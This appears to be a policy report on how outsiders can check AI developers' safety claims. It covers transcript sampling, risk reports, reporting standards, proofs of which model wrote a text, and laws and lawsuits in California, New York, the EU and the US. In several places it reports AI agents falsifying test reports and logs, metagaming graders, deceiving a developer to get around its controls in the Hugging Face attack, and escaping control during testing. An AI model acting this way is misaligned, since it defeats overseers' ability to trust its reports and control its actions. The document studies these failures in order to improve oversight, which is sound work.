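- *Sample.* An outside evaluator drew 3,000 runs at random. They contained 12 false reports, which is 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 0.7%. The developer publishes the first 300 runs drawn. It publishes the 12 false reports separately, with a warning that they are not a random sample.
- *Exclusions.* The developer decided before the draw to withhold any run containing personal data or passwords. This removed six of the 300 runs. The evaluator read all six and found no false reports.
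- *What would refute it.* The developer will withdraw the claim if independent readers, following the same instructions, find more than 21 false reports in the 3,000 runs. It will also withdraw it if someone shows that the list left out a substantial number of runs.
- *Corrections.* 5 October: first published, with 11 false reports. 19 October: a reader found a false report among the 300 published runs that staff had missed. Two new people reread all 3,000 runs and found no others. The count rose to 12, and the rate still rounds to 0.4%.

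The wording of the first line matters because people will repeat it without the rest. Here it includes the main conditions, so a journalist who copies it cannot easily turn it into a claim about everything Model X does.

The October correction was possible only because the developer had published ordinary runs as well as the 11 failures it knew about, which allowed a reader to find a twelfth.

A disclosure like this takes a lot of work. Two people who each read 3,000 transcripts, at ten minutes per transcript, would spend 1,000 hours in total, or about six months of full-time work for one person. Transcripts of agents that work for days would take much longer. A developer could not do this for every sentence in a system card, but it could for the few claims that its safety argument depends on. A sample of 300 would take only 100 hours and would still be much more informative than a handful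 of snippets.

The other entries take very little work to provide. Anthropic already logs corrections to its system cards, and any developer that has counted something already knows what it included in the count.

### Objections to publishing transcripts

Users have not agreed to let strangers read their conversations, and removing names may not be enough to protect them. A developer can sample its own staff's work, as in the example, or conversations from users who opt in, but both groups may use the model differently from other users. For claims about ordinary users, the best option may be to have an evaluator read a sample of their conversations in private and publish the counts.

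Nobody should publish a transcript that explains how to make a pathogen. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) suggest a compromise for test results. The developer would give the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a national AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in its published report. Readers would have to trust the third party, but they would know who it is and what it saw.

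Rivals can train their models on published chains of thought, which is a serious objection to releasing millions of transcripts. A few hundred provide much less to train on, though they might reveal how a developer's internal tools work. OpenAI was guarding against disclosure on an even smaller scale when it limited METR to 30 quotations from chains of thought. Developers that object to publishing their models' reasoning could still publish the prompts, tool calls and outputs, which are enough to check whether a model lied about a test.

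*Models that recognise tests.* Even a random sample of test transcripts only shows how a model behaves in tests. In one of OpenAI's tests, which gave the model a reason to falsify a log, a late training snapshot of o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of runs and showed metagaming in 54.9%. In the released model, these figures had fallen to 0.7% and 2.7%. OpenAI thinks the model may have learned either to behave well for the right reasons or to stop writing about the grader, but it cannot yet tell which. Samples from real use avoid only part of this problem, because a model may also reason about whether somebody is monitoring its real work.

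Published transcripts may end up in future models' training data. Andresen points out that this data already includes plenty of discussion about how people monitor chains of thought. A model could learn from transcripts which kinds of reasoning attract attention. Developers can add a distinctive string of characters to each file so that others can filter the file out, or release the files only to registered researchers. Neither measure is reliable once someone reposts the text.

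Agents falsified some of their own logs in the Hugging Face incident, so a published transcript should come with records that the agent could not edit.

A transcript shows what a model wrote, but usually not what training rewarded. To support a claim that no grader received the chain of thought, a developer would have to publish a sample of the inputs it sent to its graders. It could use the form described above for transcripts, but outsiders would have to trust that the inputs came from the training run in question.

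### Publishing the evidence behind a judgement

Cotra thinks the discussion has focused too much on verification, because companies' claims about risk are seldom precise enough to verify. Nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra would rather have companies and outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

Cotra thinks publishing this evidence would have three benefits. Competitors would learn from one another, since they mostly find out about each other's safety work from public documents, which rarely give enough detail to copy it. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set safety standards. And readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

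Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its code or the prompts it gave to its AI analysts. Cotra nevertheless tells careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". Readers don't have to rely on the investigators' judgement, though they still have to trust that the investigators didn't make anything up.

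Publishing sample transcripts and the record around them works best for claims about incidents and behaviour, where an investigator can quote the record. It was much less useful for METR's heavily redacted study of research at Anthropic.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, discusses a more radical proposal by the AI Futures Project, under which everyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code, and could run the same experiments. Outsiders could then check claims about training directly. The post contrasts this with METR's four-company pilot, in which METR had to justify each question in advance and could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. In the post, a friend compares the pilot to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any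 unlocked doors.

The post concedes that the proposal would destroy enormously valuable trade secrets and require the US to give up much of its lead over China. Companies are very unlikely to accept the proposal voluntarily.

### Risk reports and safety cases

A safety case is a developer's argument that its model is safe enough. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that companies should publish the evidence on both sides instead. Such a risk report would cover incidents, broken commitments, mistakes that could matter more in future, staff members' views, and risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It would not need to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

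Researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will probably look less hard for signs that it isn't, especially if the company intends to release the model anyway. Redwood proposes that the company publish a redaction policy, and that outside experts with no financial conflict of interest check each redaction against it and report whether it removed important evidence.

One objection is that developers should have to prove their models safe. Evidence of danger will often be sparse, and the company can avoid looking for it. If people hear that "there's no compelling evidence for risks", they may conclude that the company should go ahead, whereas a failed safety case would suggest that it should stop. Redwood agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers. But it expects that developers asked for safety cases would write bad ones, and it doubts that a bad safety case would alarm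 people enough to make them act. It would include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

One commenter doubted that renaming the document would change what researchers put in it. That doubt seems right if the same people write it under the same pressure. Redwood's stronger proposal is to have an independent team inside the company write the report.

Risk reports mainly help readers check claims about overall risk. They let an outsider see whether a reassuring conclusion ignores something the company knows. They are less useful for checking individual facts, unless the company also publishes records like those in the example above.

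### Reporting standards

McCaslin and colleagues offer a much more specific tool for claims about what a model can do: STREAM, a 28-item checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it report the exact version of the model, the number of runs, the safeguards that were active, an example question with the model's response, and a human score for comparison or a reason for leaving one out. They also report which results would have changed their conclusion, whether they wrote this down in advance, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether staff disagreed.

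Some of these items would fix specific problems in past reports. OpenAI, for instance, changed a published multiple-choice test of laboratory skills into an open-ended one for its o3 report. This probably improved the test, but outsiders cannot interpret the score or compare it with others unless they know exactly what OpenAI changed.

Developers should find much of STREAM easy to follow. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the standard with three earlier model reports and notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with particular outside organisations. But STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could satisfy every item and still have run a poor test or drawn the wrong conclusion, though readers would be better able to notice.

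Similar proposals exist for claims about how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends publishing standard tests of this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers give third parties access to chains of thought and disclose four measures: how natural the reasoning looks, how faithful it is, how well monitors catch misbehaviour, and how much reading the reasoning helps the monitors. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four. Redwood Research would go further and have outside reviewers run their own experiments on companies' models, including internal ones, about every six months.

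### Proving which model wrote a text

Cryptography can help with a narrower problem. An evaluator who tests a model through an interface cannot be sure that the public will get the same one. In principle, a developer could prove it in three steps:

1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The commitment does not reveal the weights, but the developer cannot change them later without detection.
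2. When the model answers a prompt, the developer also generates a proof that these weights produced this answer. If the model picks its words partly at random, the proof has to cover the random numbers too.
3. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

Generating such a proof takes far more computation than running the model, so developers could not realistically do it for every answer from a frontier model. They might manage it for a few answers that an evaluator picks at random. A developer that secretly switched models would then risk being caught.

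This makes it possible to check claims about identity, such as "this is the model that METR tested" or "Model X wrote this transcript". It provides no evidence about whether the model is safe, how the developer trained it or whether the transcript is typical.

An easier method lets readers detect later edits to transcripts. Each day the developer combines the hashes of all its new transcripts into a single hash and publishes it. If it later releases a transcript, readers can confirm that it existed on that day and hasn't changed since. Publishing one hash a day also hides the number of transcripts, which could show competitors how heavily the developer uses AI. The developer would still have to disclose the total for any claim about rates. The method can't show that a transcript was accurate to begin with. If an agent falsifies its log before the developer computes the hash, the hash will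 match the false version.

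## Legal duties to disclose and penalties for false claims

A developer that publishes evidence voluntarily can also stop. Laws can make disclosure harder to avoid by requiring a developer to publish information, requiring it to show evidence to an authority, or making it liable for misleading statements. These tools reach different steps on the scale of evidence:

| Legal tool | Main example | Step it reaches |
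|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | California's SB 53 | Bare assertion or summary figure |
| Duty to show evidence to an authority | The EU's code of practice | Data or transcripts, but only the authority sees them |
| Liability for misleading statements | State lawsuits against OpenAI | None directly, though investigators can demand internal records |

### California: summaries for the public

SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), puts its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in force since 1 January 2026, requires these developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the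 part third-party evaluators played, which they can do in a system card.

SB 53's deadline improves on earlier promises. Transformer reports that companies had told the Biden White House they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", but some people argued that this didn't mean on the day of release. Under the law, a large developer can no longer release a new frontier model and publish its safety results weeks later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

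But the section doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. A company could probably comply by naming its tests and stating that the risk was low. The 2025 evaluation reports that Stein-Perlman criticised for not explaining their conclusions might well have met the requirement.

Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These descriptions resemble METR's redaction statements, except that the developer writes them itself.

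The public learns least about models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), these summaries and the reports of safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year.

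SB 53 also bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Many claims about benchmarks or research productivity may therefore fall outside the ban.

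The ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers added this exemption by amendment and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

Suppose a company states that its graders never see the chain of thought. Its staff believe this, but nobody has checked, and the claim is false. The company acted in good faith, but a court might still find it unreasonable to make the claim without checking. The court would first have to decide whether the claim was about catastrophic risk, which could depend on how much the company relied on reading its models' reasoning.

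### New York: similar duties from January 2027

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's law, including the summaries, the grounds for redaction, the ban on false statements and the good-faith exemption. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

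The state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that these limits were originally $10 million and $30 million.

Developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody. The attack might still count if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but lawyers could dispute whether it met that test.

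### The EU: evidence for the regulator

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), asks for much more evidence, mostly in private. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs describe the code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. They drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act.

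A company that signs the code must give a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, normally by the time it releases the model. The report must contain:

- all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks (the large-scale risks that the most capable models pose), with an explanation of how the company ran and scored the tests and got the model to show its full ability;
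- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

The company may redact this report only if national security law requires it to. The report would give the AI Office most of what Stein-Perlman found missing from public reports, including what would change the company's mind.

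Five samples can show a regulator what a test looked like, but they are weak evidence about how often a model misbehaves. If a behaviour occurs in 3% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − 0.97^5 ≈ 14%

Even if all five samples are clean, the true rate of samples that aren't could be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). The AI Office can address this by asking for a larger random sample, but it may not have the staff to read much more. In 2025 the chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

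The code also bears on the dispute about training on chains of thought. Companies must report changes that affect how well safeguards work, and one of the code's examples is a model's reasoning becoming harder to read. A developer that relied on reading its model's reasoning as a safeguard might therefore have to tell the AI Office if it accidentally gave a grader access to that reasoning during training.

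The public gets much less information than the AI Office, which must treat what it receives as confidential. Companies publish a summarised report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The code's commitments on reporting and publication do not include a ban like California's on false public statements, although other laws may apply.

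According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began only on 2 August 2026. There has been little time to see how it will use them.

### The FTC investigation

In 2026, American authorities have mostly used older consumer-protection laws to investigate safety claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, opened an investigation in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas.

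The FTC sent demands for documents to major AI companies on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC can use these documents to compare what a company told customers with its own records, which outsiders cannot do.

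According to Curi, the FTC also planned to compel top AI executives to testify about their products, and later to send demands to third-party AI organisations.

Demands like these gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. They don't mean that the FTC has concluded that either company deceived anyone.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

At least eight states have sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, seven of them on 14 October, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Much of their case concerns harm to children and dangerous advice from ChatGPT, but they also argue that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause on advanced model testing, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026).

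OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said it was reviewing "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July attack on Hugging Face.

California filed its own suit in mid-November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53, so a state may not need an AI-specific law to challenge a safety claim.

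The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement that it had found nothing close to the July attack, because the other incidents may have been much milder. But the public can't tell whether they were, and the attorney general says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

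These suits are all at an early stage, and their allegations are unproven. If they go ahead, the states will probably need OpenAI's internal test records to show that the testing was inadequate. A court case could produce better evidence than any of the disclosure laws, but only about the disputed claims, and possibly years after people relied on them.

### New pledges and a call for subpoenas

Developers made new proposals of their own in September 2026. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Elon Musk suggested that rival companies test each other's models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic began doing so the following month.

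OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic can currently end METR's access at any time, but a legal requirement could make it much harder for developers to keep evaluators out.

Even a legal right of access might not achieve much by itself. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wants measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed safety checks, and a duty to fix the problems.

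Others want Congress to use its existing powers. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supported this after Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about AI's effect on its research. Mowshowitz wants lawmakers to see the full report and learn everything else Anthropic and Amodei know about the subject.

There is a good case for legally requiring Anthropic to show lawmakers its unpublished evidence, since they may have to make major decisions based on a conclusion that rests mainly on it. Lawmakers could read the evidence in private, which would reduce the risk of helping Anthropic's competitors.

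But the public only knows that this evidence exists because Anthropic gave METR access and allowed it to disclose the redactions. If Congress subpoenas only Anthropic, other developers may conclude that it's safer not to invite evaluators. Subpoenaing all the leading developers would avoid this problem. As California's complaint suggests, though, a subpoena doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

### Do these laws reward silence?

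In a comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a reader argues that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because they could be penalized for what they say in an interview or a blog post.

Penalties for false claims can discourage companies from making voluntary statements. No law required Anthropic to write that it had not rewarded Claude Opus 4.5 for the content of its reasoning. A cautious lawyer might have advised the company to leave that sentence out, and outsiders would then have had no specific claim to question.

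The fines in the new AI laws are probably too small to have much of this effect. New York's maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large:

$1 million / $500 million = 0.2%

Consumer-protection suits could be far more expensive. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as a separate violation, Arkansas's penalty of $10,000 per violation would total $1 billion. It is uncertain how courts will count violations, but the possibility of such a large penalty gives companies a much stronger reason to stop making reassuring statements.

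Companies also take risks by staying silent. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC's investigation became public amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents.

The best reply to the objection is that a company with a duty to publish can't legally stay silent. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer will face the same maximum penalty for failing to publish a required document as for making a false statement in one. Because of the duty, outsiders also know that the evidence exists, so they can fairly be suspicious of whatever is missing.

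Present law closes only part of the gap. A large developer in California has to state the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, but SB 53 does not require it to publish:

- how many tests it ran, or which results it left out;
- whether any grader saw the chain of thought;
- how much AI speeds up its research;
- anything about the results for a model it uses only internally.

The developer also writes the framework that determines which assessments it has to summarise. A company that promises fewer assessments will have less to disclose, although it must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

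The EU's code covers more of this, but developers send the details to the AI Office. New York may be able to give the public more information, because the RAISE Act lets the office that will administer it consider additional publication requirements. The office could, for example, make developers state how many tests they ran and which results they left out, without requiring them to publish transcripts or training methods.
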